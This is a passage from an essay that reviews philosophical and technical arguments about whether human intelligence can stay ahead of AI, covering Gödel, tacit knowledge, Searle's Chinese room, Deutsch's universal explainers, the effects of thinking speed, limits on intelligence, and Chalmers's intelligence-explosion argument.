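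In 1951 Gödel said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He seems to have believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not think his incompleteness theorem proved it.

### Mathematics without the extra ingredient

Penrose also tried to explain how brains could do what computers can't. He thinks consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and on laws of physics that no computer can simulate. In FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a recording of a 2024 conversation released in November 2026, he still holds that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. Most of the support for this theory comes from the Gödel argument. Critics also doubt that delicate quantum effects could influence thinking in a warm, soft brain. Even if Penrose were right, engineers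 might one day build a machine that used the same physics.

AI has become very good at mathematics without any such ingredient. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and nobody had to build self-reference into it. Models can discuss Gödel's theorem, and themselves, because they learned to discuss almost everything. Aaronson compares this with ordinary computers, which can run programs on their own code without being specially designed to.

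Gödel's theorem has not held machines back because mathematicians can in principle write nearly all their proofs in a standard formal system, usually one based on set theory. A machine confined to that system could therefore find the same proofs, perhaps including one of the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem limits what the system can prove, but it gives people no advantage on the problems they normally work on.

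Language models also make mistakes, whereas the machines in Lucas's argument print only what follows from their axioms. Turing distinguished a machine's "errors of functioning", such as an electrical fault, from its "errors of conclusion". A computer can carry out every step of a program correctly and still print a false sentence if the program draws conclusions from incomplete evidence. In reply to similar suggestions, Lucas argued that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's results. But to apply those results, someone would have to work out which statements the machine would stand by after all its corrections, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model or a person.

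### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

People know how to do many things they cannot explain. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she follows, and most people recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Hubert Dreyfus turned it into an argument against AI in the 1960s and developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In outline, he argued that computers will never match skilled people, because skilled people depend on tacit knowledge and a computer can use only what somebody has stated as facts and rules.

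This was a good argument against most of the AI of his day. Programmers tried to write down what experts know and kept finding that the rules left out most of it. The largest attempt was Cyc, a database of common sense that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. According to Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Cyc had 25 million entries after 40 years of work, but still couldn't give other programs the common sense of an expert.

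But machines no longer need anyone to state the rules. *The New Associationism* (2026) calls supervised learning the central method of modern AI. A programmer gives the system many examples with the right answers, and the system adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers come close. She can train a program to recognise cats without knowing how she recognises them herself. AlphaGo learned partly from the games of strong Go players, who often can't say why a move looks right. They passed on some of their tacit knowledge by playing, much as a carpenter does by letting an apprentice watch.

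Dreyfus recognised that this changed the debate. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that neural networks do not need explicit rules, but objected that any set of examples fits many patterns and a network may learn one that no person would. If every photograph of a tank in the training set shows a cloudy day, the network may learn to detect clouds. The brothers suspected that a machine could generalise as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs.

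This objection has held up better than the one about rules. *The New Associationism* grants that AI systems fail in ways people don't, and KataGo's trouble with loops of stones is one example. But generalising differently from people is not always worse, since KataGo also detects things in a position that professionals miss.

### Denning's version

In *Turing's Mistake* (2027), the computer scientist Peter Denning applies the argument to today's systems. He lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machines cannot learn: common sense, everyday interaction with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. He calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can work only with what someone has encoded in a physical form it can process, and tacit knowledge cannot be encoded. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't tell a student how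 she produces a beautiful sound.

The argument confuses two meanings of "encode", putting a skill into words and storing it physically. The violinist can't put her skill into words, but a microphone can record the sound and cameras can record her arms and fingers. A network trained on those recordings stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, which is a physical encoding even if nobody can read it. Presumably the violinist's brain also stores her skill physically, in a form she can't read.

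Denning comes close to accepting this. He expects neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to understand: "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs." But if machines can have tacit knowledge, its importance to human skill is no longer a reason to think that machines must be less skilled. Denning can still say that their knowledge will differ from ours, but the difference doesn't reassure him. He warns that networks of machines without human-level general intelligence could do severe harm, partly because they won't pick up what people leave unsaid.

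Recent evidence counts against Denning's claim that language models will not achieve the aim of the Turing test. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. In 2025 Jones and Bergen held five-minute conversations in which judges talked to a person and an AI at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a particular human personality, and 36% of the time without that instruction. Five minutes is too short to test everything Denning means by culture, but it is long enough for judges to notice that a machine lacks common sense.

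The argument from tacit knowledge is more convincing for manual work. The internet holds trillions of words but hardly any record of how a stiff pipe feels to a plumber just before it cracks. Companies can collect such data by putting sensors on tools and robots, but this is slow and expensive. The lack of data may well keep people ahead in the skilled trades for some time, but it is a practical obstacle and does not show that machines can never learn the work.

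Turing suspected that most claims of the form "no machine will ever do X" come from experience with existing machines. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream.

### Can a machine exceed a brain that nobody can model?

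The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more technical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In their view, human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Such a system has a huge number of interacting parts, it changes as it runs, and its surroundings constantly affect it. They argue that nobody can describe it mathematically well enough to simulate it on a computer. Building a machine with human-level general intelligence would require such a description, so they conclude that it is impossible.

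Complex systems are indeed hard to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. A brain is even harder to predict, because nobody knows all the equations that describe it.

But an engineer who wants to build an intelligent machine doesn't have to predict what any particular brain will do. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, yet their programs can simulate a realistic day of Parisian weather. Similarly, an AI doctor needs to give sound advice, but it doesn't have to give the same advice a particular doctor would have given on a particular day.

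The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can emulate a brain" to "no machine can exceed one". Chess programs play far better than any grandmaster, although their programmers never had a model of a grandmaster's brain. AlphaZero learned chess without training on any human games. People can also make an intelligent system without a mathematical model of how it works. AI companies train networks whose workings they only partly understand, and parents have children without having a mathematical model of the brain.

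Landgrebe and Smith reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas most of life is open-ended. They regard conversation as the clearest case, because people can change the subject, make a joke or refer to something that happened that morning. In a 2019 paper they argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers never had to describe dialogue mathematically. The models have arguably not fully mastered it, since they sometimes lose track of the conversation or invent facts. But a mathematical barrier should have stopped machines well before they became this good.

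To save their argument, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that only something very like a brain can cope with open-ended situations. Until recently, brains were the only things known to do so, which made this a reasonable guess. But it was never proved, and language models now cope with many such situations even though they work quite differently from brains.

### A theorem against learning from data

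A more recent argument does include a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI by machine learning. They assume she has perfect data about which behaviours people show in which situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist.

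Her standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a person might show in a situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program does something humanlike. On the right, |B_s| / |B| is the chance of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. This margin may shrink as n, the length of the description of the situation, grows, but not too fast. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be humanlike, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Dr. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time she tries.

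Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time once the situations become complicated. Their proof relies on an artificial puzzle in which someone receives a stream of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the person has to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Dr. Ingenia therefore can't have a fast learning method, because anyone could use it to solve the puzzle by applying it to the labelled examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance.

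From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles human thinking only in undemanding tests. They add that modelling one ability at a time wouldn't help, because combining the pieces would be intractable too.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The proof assumes that the learning method has to work on any pattern for which a computer can quickly generate examples. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it is highly structured. A person playing chess makes legal moves, for example, and a person writing English mostly follows its grammar. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of the patterns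 no fast method can learn.

The same proof would rule out programs that people have already built. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, each step follows as before. Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. Guerzhoy also applies the proof to telling bright pictures from dark ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of each picture's pixels.

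A better proof might avoid this problem by using the fact that people can follow complicated procedures, including secret codes, and no one can learn a good code just by looking at the messages. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning becomes much easier if the data include the written steps. If the key to the code stays secret, people without it can't learn the code either. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. To prove that it isn't, someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically, and would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that help a learning method find some patterns faster than others.

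Children are a good reason to expect such a proof to fail. They learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, and if thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, their brains do this by computing. So suitable biases evidently exist, though children got theirs from evolution and engineers might need a very long time to find equally good ones.

Language models also seem to pass the low standard that Dr. Ingenia is supposed to fail. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 possible next words or parts of words would be right once in 100,000 times, and good models predict human writing far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that writing is only a small part of what people do, and that errors will multiply in more complicated situations. They predict that rigorous tests will show that an AI that seems very human is not. Such tests do often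 reveal strange errors, but "slightly better than chance" doesn't describe the results well.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would not show that people can stay ahead of machines, because its standard is how closely a machine resembles people. If a machine answered every hard mathematical question with a short, correct proof that no person would have thought of, it would fail by Dr. Ingenia's standard every time.

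### Understanding and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle asked his readers in 1980 to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the book prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands nothing. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position, and later set out the argument in steps:

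1. A program handles symbols only according to their form.
2. A mind knows what its symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Searle's critics respond that a second mind might exist in the man's head without his knowing. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, and what machines did in 2026 will not settle it.

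The dispute over Searle's Chinese room doesn't have to be settled to decide whether humans or machines are ahead. Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. The rest of his argument would be the same if he had assumed they were better than anyone's. One can therefore accept his conclusion completely and still expect machines to outperform people at everything.

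Turing had made a similar point about consciousness. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until thoughts and emotions it had felt led it to write a sonnet. Turing replied that we can't directly observe other people's feelings either, and that we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and the machine replying that it wouldn't scan. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery to find out what machines can do.

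Searle sometimes used his argument to draw conclusions about what machines would do. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he dismissed the danger that computers would set out to destroy us, arguing that they have no beliefs, desires or motives. But Deep Blue presumably had no desire to win when it beat Kasparov. A program that reliably selects actions that lead to some result is a problem for people who want a different result, whether or not the program wants anything.

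If consciousness let people do something that machines could not do in another way, there should be tasks at which machines stay poor however much they improve at everything else. Nobody has found such a task among those that people do on a computer. Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong about intelligence, but accepts that Penrose could still be right that consciousness needs exotic physics.

Consciousness matters in one kind of work even if it makes no difference to behaviour. A lonely person may want a friend who really cares, and some concertgoers want to hear what a violinist feels. If machines feel nothing, they can't supply this, however well they imitate it. People would keep this advantage as long as others wanted real feeling, but it would not help them check a superintelligent machine's plans.

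Other critics, such as De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can share, follow and learn from, and that the AI proofs of 2026 have not given people this kind of insight. The complaint is fair so far, since mathematicians had hoped for new ideas about the primes as well as an answer. But explaining a proof clearly is a skill, and machines may get better at it.

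### Supersized machines

On April Fools' Day 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, offered seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They took familiar arguments about intelligence and replaced intelligence with size. A form of argument that "proves" there are no cranes or container ships can't be reliable, so the parody is a quick way of finding bad ones. Five of the seven have close counterparts in the debate about keeping ahead of machines:

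| Argument about size | Counterpart about intelligence |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how a person grows from a single cell, so nobody can build anything larger. | Nobody can model a brain, so nobody can exceed one. |
| "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, so it means nothing. | Intelligence has no single scale, so machines can't surpass it. |
| A person and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone. | People who use AI will always be ahead of AI. |
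| Machines can never "live large", so they are never truly large. | Machines are not conscious, so they are never truly intelligent. |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule out large machines. | Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule out thinking machines. |

The parody works best against Landgrebe and Smith, because a crane builder doesn't need to know how children grow, and an AI company may not need to know how brains think. It also works against people who argue that a machine's lack of consciousness limits its performance, since a machine can be large without being able to "live large". It doesn't work against Searle's 1980 argument, because he was talking about understanding and did not claim that the room would give worse answers.

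The treatment of Gödel is much less fair. Garfinkel and colleagues write out some equations from quantum theory, mention set theory, say the remaining details are too technical for a general reader, and announce that large machines are impossible. That is a good joke about using difficult mathematics to intimidate people. But Lucas set out his steps in plain English, and the theorem he relied on does apply to a class of machines. His argument fails because people can't be sure of their own consistency, and the parody has no similar flaw.

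The comparison also gets much of its force from the obvious fact that many machines are larger than people. In 2017 no machine was more intelligent than people in general, so readers had no equally obvious counterexample to the serious arguments. A parody can show that an argument is a bad reason for its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false.

The parody is too generous when applied to people who use machines. A person standing on a crane makes the whole slightly larger, since size can only add up. But adding a person doesn't always increase ability, because people can make an AI's answers worse when it is better than they are, as happened in experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

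The parody has no counterpart to the argument from tacit knowledge, probably because that argument rests on a testable claim about the world. Dreyfus said that programmers would never be able to write down what experts know, and he was largely right about the machines of his time.

Garfinkel and colleagues also explain, in a mock-serious footnote, why they try to prove that supersized machines are impossible when it would be easier to argue that none will arrive soon. Many of the academics who worry about these machines already accept that they may be distant or unlikely, but think it worth preparing for them anyway. Ruling out the danger therefore requires a proof of impossibility, which is far harder to find than a good reason to expect slow progress.

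## Is there any level of intelligence far above the human one?

None of the arguments about Gödel, tacit knowledge or complex systems gives a good reason to think that machines can't match people. But someone could accept that machines will match them and still expect machines to get no further, because there may be little above the human level to reach.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch's claim that people are "universal explainers" is the best-known version of the view that no level of intelligence is far above the human one. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, but Deutsch denies this. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he treats the brain's hardware and software separately. On hardware, he argues that the brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program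 given enough time and memory, and that people can use tools to add to both.

As for software, another mind would be of a higher kind only if it had explanations that no person could ever grasp. Deutsch thinks anyone who says something is beyond understanding has to explain why, since otherwise one could say it about anything. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable problems, which no general procedure can solve. But Deutsch says that even if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties without being able to calculate its values.

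The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, uses "universality" to mean the ability to keep learning and improving without limit. He finds the best evidence for it in the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, eventually dies, and may keep believing a mistaken theory for a whole career, but the community replaces its members and eventually its theories, and Hall sees no upper bound to what it can learn. He concludes that machines may be faster and have more memory, but will differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

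This argument is about humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show that any one person could understand everything science discovers. The success of science is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people may not notice the questions they are unable to ask. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes this point in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), saying that we are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine".

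LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his example is chess, because people can't remember enough branching lines of play to be good at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are approximately Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it is amazing people invented chess at all.

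If LeCun is right, machines could far exceed human intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes building AI that can learn to beat people at anything important they do, and can also do things they can't. If Hassabis is right, the answer depends heavily on how much time and memory is "enough".

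### In principle and in a lifetime

Hassabis and Deutsch both rely on the Church–Turing thesis. As stated in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), the thesis is that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute a function of whole numbers if and only if some Turing machine can. Alan Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if it has a description of that machine. A person with a pencil can do the same, so Yampolskiy thinks there is something special about the human level. Deutsch needs a stronger claim about physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he says that a computer can in principle emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as one likes.

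Unlimited time makes an enormous difference. The H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. A person who did one operation a second, without ever sleeping, would need

10^15 / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 32 million years

to do what the chip does in one second. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the thesis for this reason. All computers are equivalent if one ignores time and memory, he writes, but in the real world time can be a matter of life and death.

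The thesis also counts too many minds as equal. A patient ten-year-old with enough paper could in principle carry out every step Astra takes in proving a theorem, but would understand the proof no better than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, includes the same comparison.

Deutsch can reply that he never equated computing with explaining. But then the Church–Turing thesis doesn't support his most important claim, that people could explain anything that can be explained. A home computer from 1980 is also universal, apart from its small memory, and it explains nothing until somebody gives it the right program. People have to think of their explanations themselves, and no theorem shows that they would eventually think of every one. It is a reasonable conjecture that they could, given how well science has done so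 far.

*The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a forum essay, defends a view similar to the conjecture, arguing that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. But even if the conjecture is true, and people could understand everything in principle, they could still fall further behind machines every year. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does a thousand years of human thinking in one year. If following an argument takes a hundredth of the time needed to find it, a person would need ten years to catch up with that one year's work. By then the machine would have produced another hundred years' worth of reading.

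### How much does speed give?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) thinks people expect too much from faster thinking. Borrowing an idea from Vernor Vinge, he points out that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not replace.

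Yampolskiy says that nobody has spent thousands of years training a dog to play chess, and that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours. He compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster. The comparison works only if someone has already written the speech-recognition program. A dog has no program for chess, and it is far from clear that extra time would give it one.

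Yampolskiy also cites research on people who lack most of their brain tissue but think almost normally, which would suggest that a brain's particular structure matters less than one might expect. The best-known case is a French civil servant with a family, but his IQ was 75. Yampolskiy also replies that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. That is true of someone who can answer the questions but runs out of time. Yampolskiy accepts that the argument about the dog will remain speculation until someone can simulate a dog.

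Hall imagines speeding up a mind that can already do human work. He expected computers of a given price to become a thousand times faster in ten years, so that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run at a thousand times human speed. (This assumes that speed doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the same gain would take twenty.) A forty-year career would then take

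40 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 15 days,

which agrees with Hall's estimate that the machine would produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Even this is too long if the machine never rests. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years works 80,000 hours, and a thousandth of that is 80 hours, or less than three and a half days. The machine would get through more than a hundred careers a year. Hall exaggerates in the other direction when he says it could read an average book in one second. A book of 80,000 words takes more than five hours at 250 words a minute, so the machine would need about 19 seconds.

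Walsh and Hall can both be right, because speed multiplies whatever a mind can already do. Suppose a mathematician has a 1% chance each year of finding a certain proof, so she would need a hundred years on average. A copy of her running a thousand times faster would need about five weeks. The dog has no chance of finding the proof, so running its mind a thousand times faster would not help.

Speed helps less when possibilities multiply, as they do in chess, or when the work involves waiting for an experiment. Kelly's example is research on ageing, where nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for cells and patients to respond. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes about two days, but the project still takes four years.

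In mathematics and software, which involve much less waiting, machines that think a thousand times faster than unaided people would be far ahead of them, even if the machines never had a thought that a person couldn't have. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This is the plan to merge with machines, and the brain would slow the pair down wherever it still had to take part.

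### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly makes the more basic objection that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns. Kelly expects machines to think in many new ways that are different from ours but not above them. He adds that even two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

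In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept a definition of general intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but argue that any attempt to turn it into one number involves arbitrary choices about which tasks matter. They expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. In their view, a machine could make such mistakes and still have great general intelligence, or score highly on an IQ test without having it. They grant that some comparisons are meaningful, since a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

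Some comparisons need no common scale. Take the earlier example of writing software and running a household, but raise the machine's household score from 0.3 to 0.8. The machine now scores 0.9 and 0.8, and the person 0.5 and 0.7. If w is the weight given to software, then

0.9w + 0.8(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w)

for every w from 0 to 1. A machine that is better at everything is smarter however one weighs the tasks.

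Russell gives Kelly this answer in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and adds that a machine wouldn't have to be better than people at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, for example when recalling a sequence of digits, though psychologists dispute this because people who practise the task can do as well. By Kelly's reasoning, people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

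Only some abilities matter in any given contest. Someone trying to keep control of a machine needs to be good at planning, programming and judging people, and gains nothing from remembering where acorns are buried. People may well keep their lead in skilled physical work for longer, and machines that depended on that work would have a weakness. But Kelly would need to show that every contest people care about is decided by something they still do better, and the existence of many kinds of intelligence doesn't guarantee that.

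Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialists. The psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, agrees that a program that is clever about one thing will be stupid about others. But he draws the opposite lesson about machines, because he writes that intelligence grows when evolution or an engineer combines many specialised programs, and that there is a "limitless wealth" of new ones to build. A general AI that needs to play chess can call on a chess program. Trade-offs between quite different abilities can also be mild, since one model, Astra, reached a very high level at both difficult mathematics and unfamiliar games.

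### Is there a ceiling, and how close are people to it?

Walsh thinks the human level of intelligence is nothing special. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. Walsh argues that human intelligence is likewise just part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. He is criticising the idea that machines will suddenly improve much faster once they pass us, and he asks whether they would have to pass the average human or the cleverest who ever lived.

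The same reasoning counts against Deutsch, because if the human level isn't special, there is no reason for machines to stop there. Yampolskiy answers Walsh with the Church–Turing thesis. He and Deutsch therefore give the human level special status on similar grounds, although Yampolskiy thinks machines will probably go far beyond it. The thesis fits Yampolskiy's view better, because even very simple machines are universal if they have enough memory. Universality is therefore a minimum that people have passed, and it does not set a maximum.

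Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits. Some would come from physics, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity itself. Dunbar's number, for example, is an estimate, based on the brain sizes of primates, that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh admits there is no reason to think human intelligence is at or close to such a limit, but he sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. In 2016 he predicted that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years. Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist but thinks they may be too remote to matter. Dunbar's number fits his reply, because a limit that depends on the size of a primate's brain need not apply to a machine.

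Kelly points out that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We may be, but the existence of a maximum is no evidence that we have reached it, just as the speed of light is a maximum that the fastest runners are nowhere near.

Hutter points out that in a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, intelligence would have an upper bound, because a player who never makes a mistake can't improve. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computing. Intelligence also has a ceiling on Legg and Hutter's measure, which Hutter scales to run from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, though programs can come closer and closer to it. Hutter doubts that people are near the ceiling but says he can't rule it out.

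Even if people were near the ceiling, small differences could matter a great deal. The AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test, has compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, according to Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Once the ball is round enough, further improvement is marginal. But suppose one planner gets 99% of steps right and another 99.9%, and a plan fails if any of its 500 steps is wrong. Their chances of success are

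0.99^500 ≈ 0.7% and 0.999^500 ≈ 61%.

The second planner is less than one percentage point more reliable at each step but more than ninety times as likely to succeed overall. Real planners can often notice and fix a mistake, which would narrow the gap, but small gains in reliability still matter in long projects.

Games show roughly how close people come to perfect play. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In checkers, the champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, so he must have been very close to the limit. In chess and Go, the best human players turned out to be far below it. Go professionals improved little over 66 years, which might have looked like a ceiling until machines showed that much better play was possible. Forecasting is different because chance limits everyone. But science and engineering are far richer than Go, and the pattern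 in these games suggests that they leave at least as much room above the best human performance.

### Differences among species and people

Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that these differences are in quality as well as speed. He sees no good argument that this progression ends near the human level.

Hall thinks it might, because he believes our ancestors crossed a threshold. People and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, and roughly that many people are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but by his account their tools hardly changed for 100,000 years. He concludes that only our species had a general, unlimited ability to learn.

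Crossing one threshold of intelligence doesn't rule out another above it. The history of our species also suggests an explanation for human progress other than a threshold. People lived for most of the past 300,000 years with fairly simple tools, and inventions began to come quickly only much later, when their brains were already much like ours. Larger groups that shared more ideas may explain part of the change. If so, machines that can copy what they learn also have an advantage in sharing ideas.

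Deutsch thinks the difference between species is mostly software, and that someone who could rewire an ape's brain neuron by neuron could give it a human mind. He says the same of differences among people, except those caused by brain damage and similar defects. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that people differ in what their culture has prepared them for and in what they want to learn. He suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share. That is possible, but nobody has found such a trait, and a direct effect of genes on the brain is a simpler explanation.

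Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, machines could still overtake people. If Isaac Newton surpassed his neighbours only because he had better mental software, then the quality of mental software can vary enormously, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if Newton's were the best possible.

Hall suggests that people like Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people would never have seen, however long they took. He also estimates that scientific research requires an IQ of about 140. This is doubtful, because only about 0.4% of people score that high, while he estimates that 1% become scientists or engineers. But if he is right about Newton, an average mind would not become a great one even if it ran a thousand times faster.

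## Would a machine advantage grow, last and matter?

If intelligence can go far beyond the human level, machines could get there quickly, because they would be able to design AI themselves. Good predicted an intelligence explosion for this reason. If he was right, any lead machines gained would keep growing, and people would have little chance of catching up, because they take about twenty years to raise and educate each new generation.

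### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turned Good's prediction into an argument with explicit steps. He calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so he expects machines that match people to lead fairly soon to machines that surpass the most intelligent person.

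A machine slightly more intelligent than its designers can design one slightly more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who designed the first.

This works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose instead that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

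1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the machines never get more than about 21% beyond their designers.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both points are fair and leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

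The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers restates it with one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science. If machines that are good at programming can create machines that are even better at it, and enough programming ability eventually leads to better science, both abilities will grow.

Chalmers also lists three kinds of obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns or people not being quite clever enough to start the process, would stop the gains from building on one another. A correlation obstacle would arise if machines became brilliant at programming without getting better at anything else that matters. A war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop could also keep machines from ever using their abilities. He thinks a lack of will or deliberate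 prevention is most likely to stop an explosion.

### When growth speeds up and when it slows down

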